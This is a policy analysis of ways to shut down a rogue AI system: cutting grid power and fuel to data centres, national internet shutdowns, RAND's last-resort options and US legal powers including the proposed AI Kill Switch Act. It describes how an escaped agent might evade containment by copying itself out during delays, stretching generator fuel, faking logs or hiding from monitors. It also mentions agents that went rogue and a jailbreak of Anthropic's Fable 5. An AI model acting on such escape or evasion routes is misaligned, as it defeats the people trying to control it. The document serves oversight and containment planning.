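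Cutting off one site is much safer. A 100-megawatt load was about 0.1% of PJM's total on the morning of 22 July 2026, and losing it would have raised the grid's frequency by roughly 0.003 hertz. To disconnect several gigawatts, the grid operator should do so in steps and reduce generation to match. NERC warns that reconnection needs the same care, because a large load that returns suddenly can also upset the balance between supply and demand.

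### Powers that exist for ordinary grid emergencies

Grid operators already have some authority over data centres during electricity shortages. In February 2021, a winter storm left millions of Texas households without power while nearby industrial sites kept running. Texas responded in June 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes as including a "kill switch".

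The disconnection rule applies when the grid operator, ERCOT, has to cut off customers to prevent a wider collapse. Utilities may then disconnect sites that use 75 megawatts or more, and new sites must install shutoff equipment before they can connect, according to Utility Dive. The law firm Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* adds that the rule covers only non-critical sites connected after 31 December 2025. Where feasible, the utility must also consult the customer about how to reduce the load.

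Older data centres are therefore exempt from the rule, and the number of new ones may grow slowly for a while. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data centre connections to the Texas grid pending an audit, which could delay 49.8 gigawatts of projects (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Regulators can also impose conditions case by case. In July they approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on the condition that it rapidly cut its power use in grid emergencies (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*).

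A provision in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* shows why powers to cut a data centre's grid supply do little for containment. Once ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has used nearly all its other reserves, it may have the utility require large customers either to run their backup generators or to reduce their load. Both options relieve the grid equally, so a customer with enough generators can run them and keep every server on.

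The US Energy Department went further on 26 January 2026, when it authorised PJM to direct data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators during a winter storm (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). It issued six more such orders during the summer heat, between May and late July, to PJM and the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid from Montana to Louisiana (Hoplamazian, *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*).

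The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) took effect on the night of 3 July and lasted four days. It let PJM order backup generators to run as a last resort before cutting off ordinary customers, or while doing so. PJM was to pass its instructions through the utilities and report to the department within a day, listing every generator involved. The order exempted generators serving hospitals, emergency call centres, water treatment works and similar critical needs.

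Neither grid operator had used the authority by late July. PJM came close during the evening peak on 2 July, and early that month it warned large customers to be ready to switch to their generators within 15 minutes. That warning suggests how quickly a grid operator expects cooperative data centres to respond.

To contain a compromised AI system, officials would need orders that keep the generators off, whereas the Energy Department's orders require them to run.

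Some of the preparation could still help. Texas's shutoff equipment would let a utility disconnect a new site quickly. PJM has proposed a registry of large electricity users that would record their locations and whether they brought their own power supply. This would help responders find the right substation and predict what will happen when they open its breakers. They would also need a way to check whether the generators are running. Virginia's environment agency didn't know how many had run during the January storm because data centres don't have to report it, according to e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*.

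### A weak backstop, and the best case for using it

Colgan and colleagues give grid disconnection a low rating because they see five ways an order could fail. For example, officials might be unable to locate the hardware, the data centre might have backup power, or the law might be unclear. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) points out that an agent might also copy itself elsewhere during the legal delay.

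The Virginia events strongly support the point about backup power. The paper also criticises current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. That criticism applies to the Texas and federal powers, since a valid order under either could leave the computers running.

The white paper suggests that cutting the power might still be useful in cases like its hypothetical hacking firm, where a moderately dangerous agent runs in a known building and cannot quickly move. In a graver emergency, it suggests, officials might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles. In this middle case, those obstacles remain, but cutting the power still has some chance of working.

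Responders could improve that chance by stopping the fuel as well. The utility would disconnect every supply line to the site, the gas company would close any pipeline, and police would turn tankers away at the gate. None of them would have to enter the building or know which rack held the system. At the example site, a system that needed the full 100 megawatts would stop within two days.

Two days of backup power is far too long if the network is still connected. At ten gigabits per second, an agent could send out 216 terabytes in that time, more than 200 copies of a one-terabyte model. The agent would probably also have warning that its time was limited, because backup power systems commonly alert servers when the grid supply fails. Operators therefore have to disconnect the network before they cut the grid supply. But other tenants need the same network to move their work elsewhere before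 the fuel runs out, so disconnecting it removes their main benefit from a slow shutdown.

An operator who wants the system to survive can also turn off the other tenants' servers to make the generator fuel last for weeks or months. An agent that controls the building's management software could do the same. Blocking fuel deliveries would still limit the system to what the remaining fuel can power. That might shut down a large service, but a few servers could keep running for longer than the police are prepared to guard the gate.

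If police can surround a data centre, they can usually enter it too, and an electrician inside can open the breakers between the batteries and the racks within a couple of hours. Cutting off grid power and fuel makes most sense where entry is dangerous or nobody knows the building's layout, but it also helps while a team prepares to go in. The generators will stop when their fuel runs out, and staff who are undecided about cooperating may prefer an orderly shutdown before then.

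## Cutting off regions, countries or the whole internet

Responders can disconnect a data centre's network before they cut its power, but only if they know which building holds the compromised system. If they do not know, or if the system runs in many buildings, a government might consider cutting off a region or a whole country from the internet. Governments have often done this for political reasons, and monitoring groups have closely timed the effects.

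### How engineers take a network offline

The internet joins tens of thousands of separate networks, each run by one organisation, such as a phone company or a university. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. A network's engineers can take it offline by withdrawing its announcements. Routers elsewhere then delete the route, usually within minutes, and have nowhere to send traffic for those addresses.

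Withdrawing routes blocks only incoming traffic. When Egypt did this in 2011, some computers infected with the Conficker worm kept sending packets abroad, according to Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship and summarises research on it. Most connections failed because they need replies, but an agent could still have sent data one way to a machine set up to receive it.

Filtering can close this gap. Engineers leave the routes in place and set the border routers to discard all packets, or all except those to approved addresses. This is more precise, but the filtering equipment has to be installed beforehand.

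Governments usually order carriers to cut off internet access rather than operating the routers themselves. A mobile operator can switch off data while leaving calls on. Uganda's communications regulator told mobile operators to suspend public internet access from 18:00 on 13 January 2026, two days before an election. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many of the world's websites, reports in *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) that domestic traffic at Uganda's internet exchange fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1. Engineers can also directly disable connections at an exchange, where many networks pass traffic to one another, but that doesn't affect networks with private cables between them.

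Outside observers can count the address blocks a country still announces, send test packets and count the replies, or measure the traffic that still arrives. The results may differ, because a filtered network can keep announcing all its routes while carrying almost no traffic.

### One data centre and one missed path

Colgan and colleagues warn that an attempt to force a data centre offline can fail because of a single overlooked connection. A large site may have fibre lines from several carriers, private links to the operator's other buildings, and a mobile modem or satellite dish that engineers keep for emergencies. In a colocation building, most of the cables meet in one locked room, where the landlord's staff could unplug a tenant in minutes. If the landlord refuses, each carrier has to close its own line from outside, and the carriers may not know about the modem.

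If a site has eight paths to the outside and responders have a 95% chance of closing each one, they have about a 66% chance (0.95^8) of closing all eight. About one attempt in three would leave at least one path open.

McColo was a web host in San Jose, California, whose customers used its servers to control networks of hijacked computers. When its two main carriers cut it off in November 2008, the world's spam fell by more than half. Four days later, McColo came back online for about 12 hours through a backup arrangement with a third carrier, and its customers moved data to Russia at up to 15 megabytes a second. At that rate, they could have sent 648 gigabytes in 12 hours, slightly more than the size of the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4. McColo's carriers acted voluntarily, but in June 2009 a US court ordered the carriers and data centres serving another host, 3FN, to disconnect it.

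How much a missed path matters depends on its speed and on what the system needs to send. A satellite link that uploads 20 megabits a second would take more than four and a half days to send a one-terabyte model, so responders would have time to find the link. But it could carry instructions to agents elsewhere almost instantly.

### Egypt in 2011: a few phone calls

Egypt's government disconnected most of the country in little more than an hour. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) reconstructed the event from several large sets of measurements. Address blocks began disappearing at 22:12 UTC on 27 January, just after midnight in Cairo. By 23:30 only 176 remained visible, according to Lantern's summary of the paper. More than 2,500 came back after the shutdown, so about 7% had stayed up.

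Scientific American reported that five large Egyptian providers disconnected about three minutes apart, which suggests that officials phoned them one after another. In Computerwoche's *How Egypt pulled its Internet plug*, Andree Toonk, who developed a tool for monitoring routes, said that disconnecting took only simple changes to the main routers' configuration.

Dainotti and colleagues attribute the speed to the small number of state-controlled parties involved. The lines from all of Egypt's undersea cables ended at one building, the Ramses Exchange, which belonged to the state telecoms company (Lantern). The shutdown did not stop international traffic that only passed through Egypt. Cowie (2011) noted in *Egypt Leaves the Internet* that the main cables between Europe and Asia seemed unaffected.

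The exceptions were partly deliberate. A provider called Noor, which served the stock exchange and some banks, kept its 83 address blocks online until the evening of 31 January. The day after the cut, CircleID (2011) published a list of networks still announcing routes, which included two university networks. During the shutdown, 1% of test packets received a reply, compared with 16–17% on a normal day (Lantern).

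Egypt's routes began to return at 09:29 UTC on 2 February, and more than 2,500 were back 27 minutes later. The routers only needed their old settings restored, whereas hospitals and factories took weeks to restart after the cyberattacks described earlier. Disconnecting a network is among the easiest large-scale measures to reverse if the equipment is undamaged.

A country with thousands of independent networks cannot act this way. If officials had to phone 3,000 network owners for three minutes each, one caller would need 150 hours and fifty callers would need three hours. Some owners would refuse or not answer, and any network that kept a link abroad could carry its neighbours' traffic over it. The officials would also have to disconnect the networks carrying their own phone calls last.

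### Afghanistan in 2025: the phones went too

The Taliban authorities shut down Afghanistan's fibre-optic network at about 17:00 local time (12:30 UTC) on 29 September 2025, after two weeks of shutdowns in individual provinces. In Afghanistan International's *Afghanistan Plunged Into Blackout After Nationwide Telecom, Internet Shutdown* (2025), a Taliban official confirmed that the telecoms regulator and the ministry had given the order. The carriers had warned their customers, but the authorities gave the public no notice or official reason.

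*Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (Belson, 2025) reports that the country had 604 announced blocks of 256 addresses before the shutdown, 197 after 20 minutes and eight at the end of the day. Four of those eight were reachable through Pakistan's national carrier, and at least three of the others through an American company. *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan* (2025), by IODA, a monitoring project at Georgia Tech, put replies to the project's test packets at under 5%. Some traders got online by travelling to the border and buying Iranian SIM cards.

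Mobile phones stopped working as well. Mobile masts usually connect to the rest of the network through fibre, so cutting it can also stop calls and text messages. The shutdown lasted 48 hours.

The UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) interviewed 111 people about the shutdowns for *Out of reach* (2025). A hospital in Laghman province had a broken ambulance and no way to call another. A pregnant woman with severe bleeding waited for hours while someone travelled to the provincial centre with a message, and her baby died. A health worker in Zabul said three children had died because the hospital could not reach relatives to fetch blood. A doctor said five malnourished children died in Badghis on the first night because staff could not call in more doctors. These are the judgements of people who were present, and the mission did not compare the deaths with those on ordinary nights. The accounts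 show how the shutdown could cause deaths, but they are not enough to estimate the nationwide toll.

Emergency calls almost stopped. A hospital that normally received dozens a day from the districts received none, and people walked to police checkpoints to report emergencies. One family could not call the fire brigade when their house burned. Cash machines stopped working and nearly all banks closed, so some patients could not pay for treatment and aid workers ran out of cash for people returning from Pakistan. Madory (2025), in *Afghanistan Downs Internet to “Prevent Immorality”*, reported that flights in and out of Afghanistan had also stopped.

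The authorities cut off their own staff too, so police used high-frequency radio and sent messengers by motorcycle. Because they had no explanation, people passed on rumours that US troops had landed or that a coup was under way, and one journalist said some officials had tried to flee.

A richer country would have more backup systems but would also depend more on its networks. On 8 July 2022, the Canadian carrier Rogers made a faulty change to its routers that cut off more than 12 million customers. Debit card payments failed across the country and some emergency calls did not go through. Rogers's engineers lost remote access to their equipment, and many lost phone service, because both relied on the failed network. They needed about 14 hours to find the cause.

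### Iran in 2026: selective access

Iran has shut down its internet twice in 2026, mainly by filtering. The first shutdown came during mass protests. *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) reports that traffic fell by nearly 90% between 16:30 and 17:00 UTC on 8 January and reached effectively zero at about 18:45. There had been signs of preparation on 31 December, when a newer web protocol's share of requests on one large mobile network dropped from as much as 40% to 5%. An anti-censorship group took this as evidence of heavier filtering.

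The filters let a little traffic through. On 9 January, four universities regained access for about three and a half hours, and total traffic reached almost 0.01% of its earlier peaks. Lasting recovery began on 27 January.

Accounts conflict on how Iran cut off access. According to an analysis summarised by Lantern, Iran withdrew its routes nationwide, and even domestic phone calls were reportedly impossible. Cloudflare saw nearly all of Iran's newer internet addresses (IPv6) disappear from the world's routing tables, but the older ones (IPv4), which carried most of the traffic, stayed. Cloudflare's conclusion that Iran mainly used filtering therefore looks stronger.

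The second shutdown began on 28 February, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Traffic fell to well under 1% of its previous level and began to recover only on 26 May, 87 days later (Cloudflare, 2026). By early April, the monitoring group NetBlocks considered it the longest nationwide shutdown on record (Khaleej Times, *Iran's internet blackout longest nationwide shutdown on record*, 2026). Traffic later settled at about 59% of its level before the shutdown, according to IT Brief UK.

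Iran could keep this up for so long because it did not disconnect everything. Domestic services ran on a separate national network, as Factnameh's *The Myth of 'Domestic Internet' in Iran* (2026) explains. Selected users, some with special "white SIM cards", kept access to approved foreign sites. Other traffic may also have got out. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that a measure of Bitcoin activity rose from roughly 20% of its normal level to more than 75% before the shutdown ended, although the data cannot show who was using Bitcoin.

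This approach would contain an AI system poorly. A copy on an Iranian server could still have used the domestic network to reach other Iranian machines, and an agent that controlled an approved account could also have reached the internet outside Iran.

| Shutdown | Speed | What stayed connected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | About 93% of address blocks in 78 minutes | Stock exchange, some banks and universities | 5.5 days |
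| Afghanistan, 2025 | Two-thirds of address blocks in 20 minutes | Eight blocks, most of them routed through foreign carriers | 48 hours |
| Iran, January 2026 | Nearly 90% of traffic in 30 minutes | Under 0.01% of traffic | 19 days |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | Sharp fall within the day | Under 1% of traffic, plus domestic services | 87 days |

### Estimating the cost

Economists usually start with the part of the economy that depends on the internet:

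cost = daily output × share that depends on the internet × share of connectivity lost × days

A country that produces $1 billion a day, 5% of it online, would lose $50 million for each day of complete internet shutdown. The 5% is the weakest part of this calculation, because the loss is smaller if customers buy the same goods a week later, and far larger if shops cannot take card payments and failed customs systems hold up lorries at the border.

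The OECD estimated Egypt's direct losses at about $90 million over five days, counting the lost revenue of telecoms and internet companies but not losses in tourism or online trade. For Iran's second shutdown, a member of the country's Chamber of Commerce estimated direct losses of $30–40 million a day and indirect losses of probably twice that, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). If that rate held for 87 days, direct losses were between $2.6 billion and $3.5 billion, and total losses between $7.8 billion and $10.4 billion. War, inflation and a blockade of Iran's ports were damaging the same businesses, so these figures give little more than an order of magnitude. None of the estimates includes deaths, such as those in hospitals that could not call for help.

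### RAND's three last resorts

National shutdowns would not stop an AI system that already runs in many countries. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a system that threatens human life on a large scale and has spread, or soon will, around the world. He told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that he wrote the paper partly because "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without checking whether they would work.

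**Electromagnetic pulse.** The plan would be to destroy the AI's computers by detonating a nuclear weapon high above the ground. The explosion produces a burst of radiation that drives electric currents through wires below. The fastest part of the pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, or 500 volts across one centimetre of wire, which is enough to destroy small components.

Buildings weaken the pulse, however. A windowless building with metal siding, which many data centres resemble, reduces the field to a tenth, so the same centimetre of wire would pick up only 50 volts. The field is also strong only over a small area. Vermeer estimates that each detonation would produce more than 75% of the peak field over about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the Earth's land, the United States would need about 150 detonations, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. A higher explosion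 produces a weaker field over a larger area. A 1962 American test 400 kilometres up knocked out some streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away, but left most of the islands' electrical equipment working.

Nobody could predict the damage from an electromagnetic pulse without setting one off. The pulse might wreck the power grid but spare the data centres, and the attack would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting power to the targets would be better where they are known.

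**A global internet shutdown.** Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the internet worldwide. In one, the largest carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, would all withdraw their routes at the same time, as Egypt's providers did. Most of these carriers are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems elsewhere might reverse the change. The newer security system for routes has central keys that someone could revoke, but few networks use it.

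The second target is the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run on nearly 2,000 machines. Nine of the organisations are American and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this may be the more tractable route. Stored copies of the records would keep most names working for about a day after a shutdown. An AI could also save the numerical addresses and do without names, but few people know their bank's numerical address, so this method would hurt the public more than the AI.

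The third method is to physically disconnect cables and exchanges. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown infeasible and notes that none of the three methods would remove the AI. People would still have to hunt down the copies, without using the internet to coordinate.

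Vermeer describes two kinds of AI that could be sent against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" would break into the machines the rogue AI occupies and delete it. Either would have to be very good at hacking. The vermin should have an off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. Tight human control might leave a hunter/killer too restricted to win, but without that control it could become a second rogue AI. The hunter/killer's main advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power.

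Something similar happened in August 2003, when someone released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, from infected computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia's traffic clogged company networks and disrupted check-in at Air Canada. Welchia was far simpler than anything Vermeer has in mind, and Blaster did not resist removal.

Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, though highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them to remove a system after other measures have contained it, because the tools cannot cut it off from power or networks themselves. The order also matters because they need the network to reach their targets, so a global shutdown would stop them too unless copies were already in place.

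### Should governments prepare for an extreme case?

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper for RAND, would support shutting down critical infrastructure only if people were about to lose control of their future, and he requires very high confidence that the threat is real. But he concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. Decision-makers might then have to choose between acting on weak evidence and acting too late.

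He also argues that a partial network shutdown can be useful. Transfer times partly support this. If a shutdown cut a ten-gigabit connection to 1% of its speed, copying a one-terabyte model would take 22 hours instead of 13 minutes, which would give responders much more time to act. But copies that had already spread could still exchange short messages and keep working together.

The main objection is that these measures would disable the people fighting the AI before the AI itself. Hospitals, payments and emergency calls fail within hours, while a server with its own generator can run for days. The experiences of the Afghan police with their motorcycles and the Rogers engineers without phones support this objection, although neither group had prepared for a shutdown.

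Whether a shutdown saves lives depends heavily on its chance of success and on what happens if it fails. In an invented example, an AI would kill 100 million people if nobody stopped it, and a shutdown would kill one million and have a 10% chance of stopping it. The shutdown saves lives on average if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 10%. But if a failed shutdown also weakens the later response, so that the AI kills another ten million, the expected gain when the threat is real is only 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 million lives. That equals the number the shutdown kills, so it would save no lives on average even if the threat were certain. With a 50% chance of success, the shutdown would be worthwhile once the probability of a real threat exceeded about 2%.

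Preparation can make a disconnection more likely to succeed and leave people better off if it fails. That favours preparing for short, partial disconnections that officials can reverse within the hour, as Egypt did, rather than for nuclear pulses whose effect nobody can test. Emergency services would need radios that work without the internet, banks would need enough cash for several days, and carriers would need an agreed order in which to disconnect. These measures would also help after a storm or a broken cable, so a government could have reason to pay for them even if it doubts the risk from rogue AI.

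Choosing who stays connected is the harder part. Responders need working links, as Iran's officials had, but an agent that steals one responder's credentials can use the same links. The list of exceptions should therefore be short and limited to specific machines in guarded rooms, and staff should check each connection by telephone or radio before opening it.

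## Who can order a shutdown, and how long an order takes

Egyptian officials could take most of their country offline with a few phone calls because the carriers obeyed them. A US official who wants a developer to stop an AI model needs a law that requires the developer to act. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export rules to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release.

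### The order of 12 June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable for general use and gave Mythos only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

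The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials talked with Anthropic for hours that Friday but failed to persuade it to withdraw the model voluntarily.

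| Eastern Time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:00 | The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes, according to a source at the company |
| 17:21 | Anthropic receives the written order |
| 21:01 | A user who has read Anthropic's announcement can still use Fable 5 |
| 21:57 | Fable 5 answers that user for the last time |
| 21:59 | Anthropic's servers refuse his next request |

The last three times come from Willison (2026), a software developer who ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until it stopped answering. By that log, Anthropic took 4 hours and 38 minutes to cut off access after the written order, or almost nine hours after the phone call. Other customers may have lost access later, but The Decoder also reports that the model was shut down by 22:00. The Decoder counts the 90-minute deadline from the written order, and even by that count it passed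 hours before the cut-off.

Anthropic announced the withdrawal at least 58 minutes before Willison lost access. The delay did no harm, because nobody thought the model was acting on its own. An agent that followed the news could have used the time to copy files or create accounts.

The order covered only foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the product as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Some customers reached the models through other companies' clouds, and Anthropic had to ask Amazon to revoke access on its cloud for all users in all regions (IsDown, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*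 (2026) cites members of the British parliament who pointed out that hospitals and research groups also lost access.

Users could fall back on Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect. Willison received an error message with instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8. The software company Notion moved its customers' agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) shows that the incident stayed open for 18 days and 19 hours. Switching was easy because the government was concerned only about the newest models.

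The order could not reach other companies' models. Anthropic later tested several of these along with its own older models, and found that all of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. If those tests were sound, an attacker lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable.

The order also restricted only who could use the models. It led to a shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell its American users from its foreign ones. A developer with a good identity check could have complied and kept the model running for Americans. In OpenAI's July incident, a similar order might have barred foreign employees from using the research model without stopping the agents' attack.

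On 26 June, Commerce allowed named organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also increased refusals of harmless requests. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Negotiation and changes to the safeguards therefore took up almost all of the outage, and switching the model off and on took very little of it.

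### A legal basis that no court has tested

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. Commerce had used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The Anthropic case was the first in which the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

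It is unclear whether the law extends that far. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls it unsettled whether the developer has exported anything. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, and Rozenshtein points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access. The government has a stronger case for controlling dangerous answers, such as working attack code, because the rules cover information needed to develop controlled items. But that would justify cutting off all foreign users only if the model's filters could not be trusted to block such answers, and the two sides disagreed about that.

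Anthropic and the government settled the dispute by negotiation, so whether export controls can be used to order a shutdown remains an open question. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal charges, which probably helps explain why Anthropic complied. The next company to receive such an order might go to court instead, and if it quickly won, export controls would no longer be useful for shutting down AI models.

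### Other powers the US government has

Colgan and colleagues conclude in their white paper that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully and quickly cut power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They similarly doubt officials' powers to make carriers and landlords disconnect a site.

LawAI's legal memorandum *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* reviews the statutes that might authorize such oversight. The more promising ones include the export rules, the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block dealings with foreign parties in a declared emergency. The memorandum rates section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 as less promising and concludes that robust oversight of advanced AI would almost certainly need new legislation.

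| Power | Whom it binds | Why a compromised system might keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Companies supplying technology to foreigners | Americans may go on using the model |
| CISA's emergency directives | Federal civilian agencies | Private owners need not comply |
| Energy Department emergency orders | Grid operators and large electricity users | They address shortages and let generators run |
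| Court orders | The parties that the judge names | Evidence takes time, and owners abroad are out of reach |
| Presidential emergency powers | Depends on the statute | Nobody has tried them for this purpose |

In September 2026, a federal appeals court made the electricity route harder by striking down an Energy Department order that had delayed the closure of a coal plant in Michigan. *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) reports that the judges found the department's definition of an emergency too broad and warned that it would encourage the government to intervene often without legal basis. The government still uses emergency orders for actual shortages. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes one from October that allows large customers to be switched to backup power. An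 order to cut off a data centre because of what its computers were doing would not address a shortage, so a court that rejected the coal plant order would probably be sceptical of it.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before wide release. The arrangement is voluntary and gives nobody the power to stop a model already in use. The White House says it finalised the procedure on 1 August but has not published it, and in September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for documents on it and its legal basis (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026)).

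### Going through the courts

Colgan and colleagues see a court order as the realistic way to force private firms to act if they refuse. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if the applicant shows that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it.

In the white paper's hypothetical case, a hacking firm's agent has broken into hospitals and utilities from rented space in a data centre. Government lawyers would first have to identify the law being broken, which is easy here because breaking into computers is a crime. They would then have to show that the agent is responsible and runs in that building, and finally decide whom the order should name. The firm may not believe anything is wrong, because the agent feeds it false logs, so the lawyers would do better to name the building's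 owner as well. The owner controls the power to the firm's racks, and a court order would give it a defence against any claim for breach of contract.

A court order can work, as it did against the web host 3FN in 2009. The judge might need only hours to issue it. Collecting the evidence is likely to take longer, because investigators would have to trace the attacks back from the victims, as they would for any intruder. If the agent moved to another state or a second hosting provider in the meantime, the lawyers might have to go back to the judge with a new list of names.

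### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the federal government direct power to order a shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the director of CISA.

A company is covered if it meets three conditions. It operates a covered AI system or a product built on one, it makes that system available to others through a hosted service or something similar, and it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. At $3 per chip-hour, $100 million pays for 5,000 chips running for about nine months. As training methods improve, a model of a given ability will cost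 less to develop each year and could fall below the $100 million threshold, but the Secretary would have to revise the definitions annually.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill does not define "shut down" or mention training, although OpenAI had to stop both training and inference in July. It also does not require companies to keep a list of running copies. OpenAI missed a checkpoint for several days because it had no such list. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system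 down, so companies might have to build these abilities before the standards are published.

**When the government may order a shutdown.** The Secretary must determine, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
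- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission

The Secretary cannot act until an incident has happened, but only one of the four kinds of incident requires any damage. For example, an agent caught hiding its actions would be enough.

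A user's successful jailbreak fits none of the four well, so the government probably could not have issued the June order under this bill unless the model had pursued a goal of its own. But the bill does not repeal the export rules, and the government could still use them in such cases.

**How fast a company must act.** The bill sets no deadline for the shutdown itself, so the Secretary would have to write one into each order. It does require the company to carry out three accompanying duties "as soon as practicable": preserving the weights and activity records, notifying users, and confirming to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. CISA must then check compliance through audits, inspections or technical records, which is useful because verification has often been the weak point. The duty to notify users is riskier, because an agent with access to a customer's email could read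 the notice.

**How a company can object.** Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company could also, within 60 days, ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Unlike a temporary restraining order, a shutdown order would have no expiry date.

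The maximum fine for ignoring a shutdown order is $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The higher fine is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only about 15% of daily revenue for one that earns $50 billion. If most of the larger company's revenue came from the model in question, paying the fine would be cheaper than shutting the model down. The Secretary can also refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to enforce the order, and that would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

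### Would the bill have covered the July incident?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill "in light of" OpenAI's disclosure (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also linked the bill to the attack on Hugging Face when endorsing it (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*). But the bill's text is time-stamped 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible for the attack, and it fits the incident badly.

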